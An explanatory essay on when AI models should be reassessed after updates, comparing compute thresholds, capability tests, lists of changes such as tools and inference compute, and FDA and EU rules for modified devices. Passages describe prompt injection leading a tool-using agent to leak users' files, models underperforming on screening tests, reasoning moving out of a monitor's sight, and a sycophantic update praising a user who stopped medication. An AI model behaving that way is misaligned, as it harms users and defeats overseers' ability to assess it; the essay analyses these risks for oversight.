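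The condition about known differences covers changes that benchmarks can miss. If the company that added a browser ran the benchmarks without it, the scores might not change at all. But the company knows that it has given the model access to live websites, so it would have to explain why this doesn't materially raise the risk.

Passing the test reduces the work of a reassessment but does not remove the need for one. The provider can skip the independent outside evaluation. After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the update that it otherwise owes the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It must still identify the risks,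 judge whether they are acceptable and write the report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

### Effective compute and risk tiers

Developers who follow the Code also need to decide when to run tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows how such a developer might turn the Code into a procedure, though METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does not recommend it as good policy. The imaginary developer runs light tests each time "effective compute" doubles, after each phase of post-training, before giving the model new tools, and before letting new teams use it. The template's rules for running the full process closely follow the Code's.

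Effective compute is the amount of compute that an older training method would have needed to produce an equally capable model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and then adds a round of reinforcement learning that takes 2 × 10^23, or 2% more. If the original method would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, effective compute has tripled. The EU's one-third rule would count this as a 2% increase, while a rule based on doublings of effective compute would require tests.

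To estimate effective compute, a developer can train a series of models of different sizes by the same method, plot their scores against compute, and find the amount of compute that corresponds to the new model's score. So after post-training, effective compute is a capability measurement expressed in FLOP. The estimate depends on which scores are plotted, because the same training may triple effective compute on mathematics tests and leave it unchanged on biology tests. The measure is most useful during the first large training run, when the method isn't changing much and the developer can schedule tests in advance.

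A doubling shows how much the model has changed, but not how close it is to being dangerous. The Code addresses this with risk tiers. Samwald and colleagues ask providers to define measurable capability tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

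Suppose an update takes a model from one-hour challenges to four-hour ones, a large jump that still leaves it below the tier. Another update takes a different model from seven hours to eight, a small improvement that moves it into the tier. A trigger based on the size of the change would probably catch only the first update, and a trigger based on the tier would catch only the second. A developer needs both triggers, and needs to test more often as a model gets close to a tier.

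OpenAI uses a tier of this sort. Its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level. It responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily. A tier can therefore prompt action before anyone has established that a model has reached it.

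### From no successes to eleven out of eleven

Outside testers have since measured how much Astra's capabilities changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

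The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation also had no security team watching, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are reasons to doubt that the model would do as well against a real company, but weaker reasons to doubt the difference between the models, provided they all faced the same conditions.

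Nobody needed a trigger to see that Astra should be assessed, since OpenAI gave it a new name and number. The result is useful here because it shows what a capability trigger would have to work with, especially alongside a second set of measurements. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security company, compares the same two models on several other tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
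|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% | 100 | undefined |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 4.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 2.0 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 2.3 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 | 2.2 |

Every row shows a large improvement, which is good evidence that capability tests can detect a jump. But a threshold such as "a 20-point gain" means little unless the rule specifies the test. That threshold would miss the jump on the medium challenges, and a rule that fired when the score tripled would miss it on three of the five tests and be undefined on Zero Energy. A trigger based only on FrontierCyber's "elite" challenges would not have fired, because neither model solved any of them.

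Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can stop working as a trigger. It separates Sol from Astra perfectly, but it can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, because both succeeded every time. No later OpenAI update can score higher, however much better it is at hacking.

Partial scores are also useful on easier tests. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps needed to compromise an easier network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 steps. A tester who recorded only complete successes would have given Opus 4.6 a zero and missed that it completed half the steps on average.

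### A wait before the next model

Most of these proposals aim to have a model assessed before customers receive it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), is also concerned with what happens inside the company. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so even before it goes on sale, a much stronger model can speed up work on its successor. His five principles for legislation include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

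Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for the company's own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

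This is also a capability trigger, but crossing the threshold starts a waiting period. A wait is simple to enforce and allows time for a reassessment. But 14 days is half the four weeks that the Code's drafters consider appropriate for most evaluations, so the wait could end before Anthropic's evaluators finish testing. The longer wait would leave time for a full evaluation and some repairs. The commitment as quoted also doesn't quantify "advances the frontier", so someone at Anthropic has to decide whether an improved version of an existing model counts.

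Critics have mostly objected to the length of the wait. Häggström thinks AI development should stop and finds 14 days absurdly short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. This is a good objection to the wait as a way of slowing AI down, but it matters less if the purpose is to finish a safety assessment before relying on the model.

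### Testing to find out whether to test

An obvious objection to a capability trigger is that a developer must run tests to find out whether it needs to carry out an expensive set of tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that measuring a change in behaviour may be moderately burdensome. A compute trigger takes almost no work by comparison, and a developer can apply it before training begins.

Using capability tests to decide whether a model needs a full reassessment may seem circular, but part of the answer is that these tests are only one part of that reassessment. Running a benchmark first to see whether the rest is necessary is like taking someone's temperature before sending them to hospital.

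Providers can also reduce the work by screening each update with a quick test before deciding whether to reassess it fully. The Code's lighter checks do this, and METR's template shows how they could fit into a company's routine. For the provider with monthly updates, assessing every update fully would take evaluators 240 working days a year. If a screen took two days and three of the twelve updates failed it, they would spend 24 days on screening and 60 on full assessments, or 84 in total. The saving depends on how many updates fail, and the provider should make the screen strict enough that some harmless ones do. A needless reassessment takes a month of work, whereas a dangerous update that passes the screen is released to the public without a full assessment.

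Even demanding tests can be cheap to run once somebody has built them. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against the Zero Energy network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A developer could afford that for every update. Building the network is the hard part, but a public institute could do it once for everyone. The institute would have to keep building harder networks as models reached the top score.

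The objection is stronger for biological weapons. A developer can test directly whether a model can break into a simulated network, but no automated test can check whether its advice would help a novice grow a virus. The closest equivalent is a study in which people attempt the work with and without the model's help, which is far too slow for a monthly screen. Written questions are quick, but they test knowledge more than practical help. A screen also records only what the model does during the test, so it can miss a model that underperforms, or one that has become more willing to misuse the abilities it already had. For these risks, a developer would need another trigger for reassessment, such as the kind of change it has made.

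## The case for listing kinds of change: tools, modalities, inference compute and architecture

A trigger based on the kind of change needs no measurement. A regulator writes a list, and a developer that makes any change on the list must reassess the model, regardless of how little compute the change took or how the model scores on benchmarks. The obvious entries are new tools, a new modality (a form of input or output, such as speech or images), more inference compute, and a new architecture (the design of the network).

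The main argument for a list is that some changes let a model cause harm in ways it couldn't before. A model without an email account can't send a fraudulent email, however well it writes one. Once a developer connects it to an account, it can, even though its weights and its scores on written tests haven't changed. The size of the change is a poor guide to the added risk here, because the model can now take an action that was previously impossible for it.

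Listed changes are also easy to detect. For example, someone has to configure a tool before a model can use it, which leaves a record, and customers can often see the tool in the product. An inspector can confirm the change without an estimate of the training compute or an agreed benchmark. Developers know about the change in advance, so they can plan for a reassessment.

### Tools turn advice into action

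A language model only produces text. To give it a tool, a developer writes software that looks in that text for requests in an agreed format, such as the address of a web page to open. The software opens the page and adds the contents to the model's next input, and the model then writes another request. A person using a model with tools may need much less skill and patience, because the software carries out steps that the person would otherwise have to read, understand and carry out themselves.

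Tools also give outsiders a way to influence the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the model will follow them. The attack might make a chatbot with no tools give a wrong answer, but it could make a model that can read someone's files and fill in web forms send those files to the attacker.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3, released in July 2025. The product gained several tools at once: a visual browser, a terminal for running code and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI warned that prompt injections could do more damage than in earlier products because the model had more tools at the same time. In one test, attackers tried to make the model fetch sensitive data and send it out through the browser. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of these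 attacks, compared with 75% for an earlier browsing product built on o3.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product classified this way. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. It chose the classification as a precaution, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and this one was a little better. It reasoned that several improvements that each look minor could together carry a model across the threshold.

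The tests show that the effect of tools depends heavily on the task:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure laboratory know-how (unpublished multiple-choice questions) | With and without browsing | Some gain |
| Replicating AI research papers | With and without browsing | No gain |
| Interview questions for AI research engineers | With and without browsing | No gain |
| World-Class Biology, 10 questions that need a literature search | ChatGPT agent and o3 | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 |
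| Virology Capabilities Test, 15 hard questions | ChatGPT agent and o3 | Neither could answer them |

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the last two tests. It chose the ten literature questions because o3 usually got them wrong and a thorough search should help, so the result does not estimate the average gain across biology. Ten questions is also a very small sample, and if ChatGPT agent had been no better than o3, it would still have got four or more right about one time in twenty. ChatGPT agent was a newly trained model, so its training may explain some of the improvement.

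SecureBio accidentally came closer to isolating the effect of the tools. Partway through its testing, ChatGPT agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. The agent then scored lower than o3 on the two sets of laboratory questions SecureBio was running at the time. Each set had only ten questions, but the drop suggests that much of the agent's advantage came from its use of tools.

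Measuring the effect of a browser is hard because a model may find the test answers online. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on a test about repairing faulty laboratory protocols. The score fell after OpenAI did more to remove leaked answers.

ChatGPT agent's new terminal made almost no difference to its hacking scores, which were about the same as o3's. OpenAI gives every model in these tests a terminal and standard hacking tools, which helps explain the result. The tests of o3 had already covered what a model could do with a terminal, even though users first got one with ChatGPT agent. So a new tool calls for a full reassessment mainly when the last assessment didn't include it.

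For some tasks, comparing a model with and without tools is unnecessary. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's paper on the Zero Energy network, tested whether models could find and exploit a way in by themselves. A model that can only write text would score zero because it cannot access the network. The same weights can therefore be harmless or highly capable on this test, depending on whether the model has a terminal.

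### More computing per answer

Inference compute is less obviously a "kind" of change, because every answer uses some. It is still worth listing because a developer can make a model much more capable by raising the compute limit in a settings file.

The evidence comes mainly from cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models released up to November 2025 far larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models could solve about 8% of its tasks only with a budget above 10 million. An average attempt at the full budget cost around $10, so an attacker could easily afford many.

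AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In symbols,

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

where b is the gain per doubling. To illustrate what is at stake, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so b is roughly 5.4 points. The same model would succeed about 18% of the time with 10 million tokens. A provider that tested it at 10 million and then let customers use 50 million would have assessed an 18% model and released a 30% one.

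The formula suggests that the trigger should count doublings instead of tokens, because going from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. The count should start from the budget that the testers used. If they tested with 50 million tokens and the product allows 2 million, the provider could raise the limit to 10 million without exceeding what it has already assessed.

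The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with up to 100 million tokens and reports that performance was still rising at that limit. On the 32-step network, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps on average with the full budget, according to The Decoder. AISI notes that results from METR suggest some software engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way from larger token budgets. AISI's own samples were too small to determine exact success rates.

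A capability test can easily miss an increase in the number of tokens a model is allowed to use. The AI Security Institute caps one set of tasks at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate how long a task they can handle. The cap is sensible for comparing models, but a provider that screened updates with a capped test would get the same score before and after raising its customers' token limit, since the test never uses the extra tokens.

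A change to the limit is at least easy to notice. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a response. The update kept the name of the July version, so a rule based on new model names would not have covered it, but anyone who opened the product could see the slider. OpenAI published a new safety report and treated the update as High for both cybersecurity and biology. However, a limit on a single answer doesn't stop a user from running a model many times and keeping the best result, and users can start doing this without any change by the provider.

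### What a new modality adds

The European Commission already uses modality to decide which models are general-purpose. It singles out models that generate language, in text or speech, because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission believes no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities. A model that only plays chess falls outside the definition even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. Models that generate images or video from text can qualify, because people can use them flexibly, but the Commission regards them as typically narrower.

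By this reasoning, adding speech to a model that already writes text should add little breadth, because the model knows the same things and reasons in the same way. Speech does change whom the model can reach and how, since it can telephone people, and a listener may not realise that the caller is a machine. The Code's description of harmful manipulation gives particular weight to long exchanges and to people who can't reasonably detect the influence, and a convincing voice makes both more likely. A provider adding speech therefore has good reason to reassess manipulation, but much less reason to repeat its tests on nuclear weapons.

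Image input makes it easier to ask for help, because a novice whose experiment has failed can send a photograph of a problem they may not know how to describe. OpenAI tests this with 350 text-and-image questions about virology experiments. Every model it compared, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. Images could also get past safeguards designed for text, so a provider needs to retest those safeguards. When OpenAI sent forbidden requests combining text and images to ChatGPT agent, the model responded safely in about 98% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the category.

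Computer use, in which a model looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, belongs with tools, although it resembles a modality. Samwald and colleagues classify it as a tool in the Code. It may be the most important entry on the list, because a model that can operate an ordinary browser can try anything a person could do on a website, without a purpose-built connection to each service. OpenAI responded by blocking some sites, training the model to ask before purchases and other consequential actions, and pausing it on sensitive pages such as online banking when the user stops watching.

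### New architectures and unreadable reasoning

A new architecture usually requires a new large training run. The Commission treats that run as the start of a model's lifecycle, so the new model would need a full assessment before release even without an architecture trigger. The trigger matters most when a developer changes the design of a model it has already trained.

The Code deals with architecture mainly through reporting. Under Measure 7.5, a provider must tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the wider picture of systemic risk. Examples include a new architecture that makes models substantially more capable or cheaper to run, and a model whose chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before its answer) has become harder for people to read.

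Developers use models' readable reasoning to supervise them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors everything the model does during a task, including its chain of thought. If a redesign moved much of that reasoning out of text and into the network's internal calculations, the monitor would have less to read and could miss a plan to cheat or cause harm. The redesign might take little compute and leave the model's score on every capability test unchanged, in which case neither the compute trigger nor the capability trigger would prompt a reassessment. A list with an entry for "reasoning is less readable" would prompt one, though someone would have to judge how much less readable the reasoning had become.

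Other technical changes leave the model's behaviour untouched. Pacchiardi and colleagues include here changes to the algorithms that compute a model's outputs, such as processing more requests together, provided the outputs are identical and the model interacts with people and its surroundings at a similar pace. If a rewritten algorithm produces identical outputs at a tenth of the cost, the same money buys ten times as many tokens, or 3.3 doublings. For the model in AISI's illustration, that would add about 18 points to the success rate. A list could therefore safely exempt changes that preserve the outputs only if the model's speed and running cost also stay about the same.

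### The Code's rule in full

Samwald and colleagues combined a list of changes with a test of whether those changes matter. The trigger points for the Code's light tests (Measure 1.2) can be based on time, training compute, inference compute, stages of development, user access or affordances. Providers also monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. A worrying finding from the light tests, the monitoring or a serious incident can lead them to extend the assessment or repeat it in full.

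Measure 7.6 determines when a full reassessment is due for a model already on the market. Before release, the provider has to write down why it considers the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The Code gives five examples of grounds for believing that something has materially undermined the justification:

- One of the conditions that the provider wrote down has come about.
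- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- The way people use the model, or build it into other software, has changed materially or will.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as better testing methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

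Separately, the most capable models need an updated report every six months, with some exceptions.

The requirement to finish before release applies only to deliberate changes. In other cases, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the finished report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one at once, but this extension covers only delivery.

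The ground about inaccurate assessments can apply even when nobody has modified the model. For example, given AISI's work on token budgets, a provider that had tested a model's hacking ability with 2 million tokens would have reason to think its result was too low, and might have to do a full reassessment.

The provider must first decide whether a new tool changes enough to matter, because the Code includes the word "materially", so the Code is not a pure list. The list still has a practical effect, since a provider that adds a browser can't plausibly say it overlooked the question.

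### Whether tools are part of the model

Pacchiardi and colleagues appear to reject the basis of this approach, since they don't count tools, scaffolding or better prompts as changes to the model. They also don't count a chatbot's memory of facts about its user, because that memory only changes the text the model receives. The Code, by contrast, requires providers to consider tools and other software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

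Much of the disagreement disappears because Pacchiardi and colleagues ask when a model counts as new, whereas Samwald and colleagues ask when an existing safety case has stopped being reliable. Giving a model a browser can make its safety case unreliable without making it a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also acknowledge that tools change a model's affordances, and they deliberately leave open how far a regulator should take system-level components into account.

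Their distinction would work badly as a trigger for reassessment. They count fine-tuning as a change to the model, including fine-tuning that teaches it to use tools. A developer that trained a model to use a browser would have modified the model, but a developer that described the same browser in the prompt would not. As models get better at using unfamiliar tools from a written description, fewer developers will need to fine-tune them for tool use, and a trigger that ignored prompts and tools would miss more of the changes that matter.

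Counting tools creates a practical problem because the original provider often doesn't add them. Thousands of outside firms may connect a model to their own software. Under the Code, testers must anticipate those tools, based on integrations the provider is planning or knows about from similar models. That seems the right division of work for common tools such as browsers and terminals. It works less well for unusual connections, such as those to laboratory equipment, which the provider may not hear about until something goes wrong.

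### Calculators and outdated lists

Critics can fairly object that a list will catch trivial additions, such as connecting the model to a calculator or a weather forecast. A provider that had to spend four weeks reassessing the model after each such addition would probably stop adding useful features or start interpreting "tool" very narrowly.

Much of this problem comes from listing tools by name. A better list would describe what a tool lets the model do, such as run code, spend money, contact people, read private files or operate physical equipment. Adding a calculator would not trigger a reassessment, because it does none of these. The provider could also assess a whole class of tools at once. After testing the model with access to one service for storing private files, the provider would need only a light check before adding a similar one.

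Minor additions can be dangerous in combination. Reading private files is fairly safe if the model can't send anything out, and browsing is fairly safe if the model has no secrets to leak, but a model that can do both can leak the files to a malicious website. OpenAI's reasoning about small steps in biology also applies to tools. The provider should compare the model's complete set of tools with the set it last fully assessed, because comparing each version only with the previous one might never show a material change.

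The list should also have its own entry for loosened limits, which a list of new tools would miss. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with its memory switched off and tight limits on what the terminal could download, and said it might revisit both. Relaxing these restrictions would add no new tool, training or modality, but it would undo protections that OpenAI relied on at launch.

The complaint that lists go out of date is harder to answer. According to AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests until November 2025, because many models got stuck early and wasted the extra tokens. A regulator writing a list in 2024 could therefore reasonably have left out inference compute. Even the recent list of trigger points in METR's template includes new tools but not an increase in inference compute.

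Samwald and colleagues make their list open-ended, so that a provider must also consider changes nobody thought to include. This loses some of the certainty that made a list attractive, because an inspector can quickly check whether a provider added a browser but not whether it overlooked an unlisted change. A regulator could keep a short closed list of changes that are easy to verify and clearly important, such as code execution and computer use, and revise it every year. For any other change, someone has to judge whether it makes the model less safe.

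## The case for judging each change by its effect on safety

A regulator could tie the trigger directly to safety, the outcome that matters, instead of using a threshold or a list of changes. A developer would have to fully reassess its model whenever a change could significantly affect safety. The developer would decide whether each change meets this test, record its reasons, and be held responsible if the decision turns out to be wrong.

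The main argument for this approach is that no single number tracks risk. Giving a model a web browser can make it more dangerous without using any more training compute, and a model can become more willing to help criminals without scoring higher on capability tests. A rule that relies on one number will therefore be wrong about some changes, and a developer that stays under the threshold has obeyed the rule even if people get hurt. If the rule instead depends on how a change affects safety, the developer has to look for dangers that the regulator didn't think of.

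Other triggers would probably miss a change like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay from the non-profit The Future Society, describes how the update made the model sycophantic. When a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and had a spiritual awakening, the model replied that it was proud of them. Such a change needn't involve much training or any new tools, and tests of hacking or biology wouldn't detect it. Someone who asked how the update might affect a vulnerable user could have caught the problem, but a safety-based trigger only helps if somebody thinks to ask the right question.

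The word "could" is important in this trigger because a developer can't know whether a change has raised the risk until it has done the assessment, but it can often see a plausible way for the change to affect risk. American regulators have applied a test with this wording to medical devices for decades, so there is some experience of how it works.

### The US rule for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The maker's application is called a 510(k). *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 US authorisations of AI devices between 1995 and June 2026, of which 96.2% were 510(k) clearances.

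Under a binding FDA regulation, a maker needs a new 510(k) before it sells a device with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change in its intended use, meaning what the maker says the device is for. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is nonbinding guidance that explains how the agency applies this regulation to software.

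A maker that changes its software to make patients significantly safer will probably need a new application, because a change powerful enough to help could also go wrong. If a change could significantly affect safety, for better or worse, the maker must apply even if the new version passes every routine test. If the maker has decided not to apply and a test then gives an unexpected result, it must reconsider.

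Makers often can't estimate how likely a software failure is, because software tends to fail the same way every time the same conditions arise, and statistics on wear and breakage don't help. When a maker can't estimate the probability of harm, FDA tells it to judge the risk by severity alone. This rule would be demanding for general-purpose models, since nobody has good statistics on how often a model would help someone build a weapon, and the harm would be extremely severe.

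The maker must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, so that small changes are assessed together. Suppose each of ten updates makes a heart monitor miss another 0.2% of dangerous rhythms. No update looks important when compared with the version before it, but the tenth version misses 2% more of them than the cleared version did, and the maker may well have had to apply to the FDA before then. If the maker decides it doesn't need to apply, it must still document the change, and FDA investigators can ask for the records.

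The test's weakness is its wording, and the agency acknowledges that it and the makers sometimes interpret "significant" and "major" differently. It tried to update its 1997 guidance in 2011, but companies said the new version would greatly increase the number of applications, and Congress had it withdrawn in 2012, according to Sidley (2017), a law firm. The regulation itself hadn't changed. The regulator's reading of the words can make the test much more or less expensive, so companies have a strong reason to fight over that reading.

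### One software change, question by question

The 2017 guidance turns the test into four main questions. One of its hypothetical examples is a device that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient develops a life-threatening heart rhythm. The maker wants to improve the detection algorithm. FDA answers only the last question for this device, so the answers below to the earlier questions are assumptions.

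1. *Is the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?* No. If it were, the maker could usually record the change and release it.
2. *Does the change only restore the device to the specification of the last cleared version?* No. The maker is trying to improve detection, so this isn't a simple bug fix.
3. *Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't already control, or does it require new or altered safeguards against such harm?* Assume that it doesn't, because the maker had already planned for missed alarms and its safeguards still work. Serious harm means an injury that needs professional treatment, permanent impairment or death. The maker has to judge the severity as if the safeguards weren't there.
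4. *Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its medical job?* Yes. The new algorithm changes which rhythms the device detects, so the maker must submit a new 510(k).

The flowchart doesn't cover changes in intended use. A companion text, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), addresses those.

Other examples in the software guidance show how much depends on the way a change works:

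| Change | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory analyser works 20% faster because samples react for less time | New application | The test results could change |
| A laboratory analyser works 5% faster because it moves samples more quickly | Record on file | The chemistry is the same |
| A surgical robot lets its instrument move further before an emergency stop | New application | The change loosens a safeguard |
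| A surgical robot calculates the same movement limit more accurately | No new application on the safeguard question | The safeguard still meets its specification |
| An infusion pump replaces one blockage alarm with two more specific ones | New application | The alarm prevents serious harm |

In both cases, the robot's maker wanted to reduce false alarms. Similarly, a chatbot developer can make its filter better at recognising dangerous requests, or it can let more borderline requests through. Either change would reduce complaints about needless refusals, but only the second loosens the safeguard.

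These questions also give a fairly clear answer for the company that added a browser to its model. The browser creates new risks, such as prompt injection. If the harm could be serious and the last assessed version had no safeguard against it, the company would have to reassess the model. The company also fine-tuned the model on a few thousand business documents. That change is harder to judge, because the company may not know how the training will affect the model's behaviour outside its business.

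### Approving changes in advance

A maker that retrains its algorithm regularly could end up submitting a new 510(k) each time. Since 2022, American law has let it ask for approval of future changes when it first applies, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts:

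- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and the performance it expects from them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the algorithm, test it and release the update. It includes the results that each new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests and safeguards will control the risks.

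The agency reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can release the listed changes without another application, provided the maker follows the protocol. The agency wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and they must keep the device within its intended use. The maker can also propose automatic updates, but these are more complicated to review, and the agency suggests setting clear limits on them.

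One of the agency's hypothetical plans covers software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker intends to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. In the protocol, the maker commits to showing that the retrained version significantly reduces false alarms and that the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained version meets both conditions, the maker can release it and update the labelling.

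In another scenario for the same device, the maker finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. But the plan included no tests of prediction, so the maker needs a new application, even though the software is no worse at its original task.

A change can also fall outside a plan because the maker doesn't follow the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker carries out a planned change but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so it also needs a new application. Releasing an update that departs from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the agency can seek to have it seized.

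The developers of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, used such a plan to update it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original in tests on patients whose data wasn't used in training. The developers also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse for any of them.

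Most makers don't use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found one in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 30 among the 295 cleared in 2025, or 10%. The two counts may have used different methods, so the apparent fall may not be real. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, in a research letter reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Many makers may rarely update their algorithms, or they may find it hard to describe useful changes precisely enough in advance. If the second explanation is right, such plans would probably be even harder to use for general-purpose models, which developers change much more often and less predictably.

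### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies a similar test to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

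Article 3(23) covers a change if compliance "is affected" as a result, while recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers one that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The recital's wording is closer to the American "could" and makes more sense as a trigger, because a provider may need the new assessment to find out whether the system still complies. But the article is the binding text, and a provider could argue that it requires an actual effect.

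The Act also exempts certain planned changes. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and covered in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also carries out the initial assessment itself, so it can decide how much future change to allow itself without the outside approval that an American maker needs.

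The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. There is therefore no enforcement record yet to show how regulators will interpret "substantial".

The most detailed recent analysis is CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that the paper belongs to. Schnurr considers a retailer that uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions as well, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes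 are much less clear:

- The retailer retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different groups of people.
- It lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and the system's accuracy changes significantly.

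CERRE also describes a hospital where a change to one system causes problems in others. The first system estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarms after surgery. The maker of the first system retrains it, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The update follows a plan made in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive different estimates from the ones they were tested with, and the alarms may become less reliable. A provider that judges only the effect on its own product could conclude in good faith that nothing is wrong.

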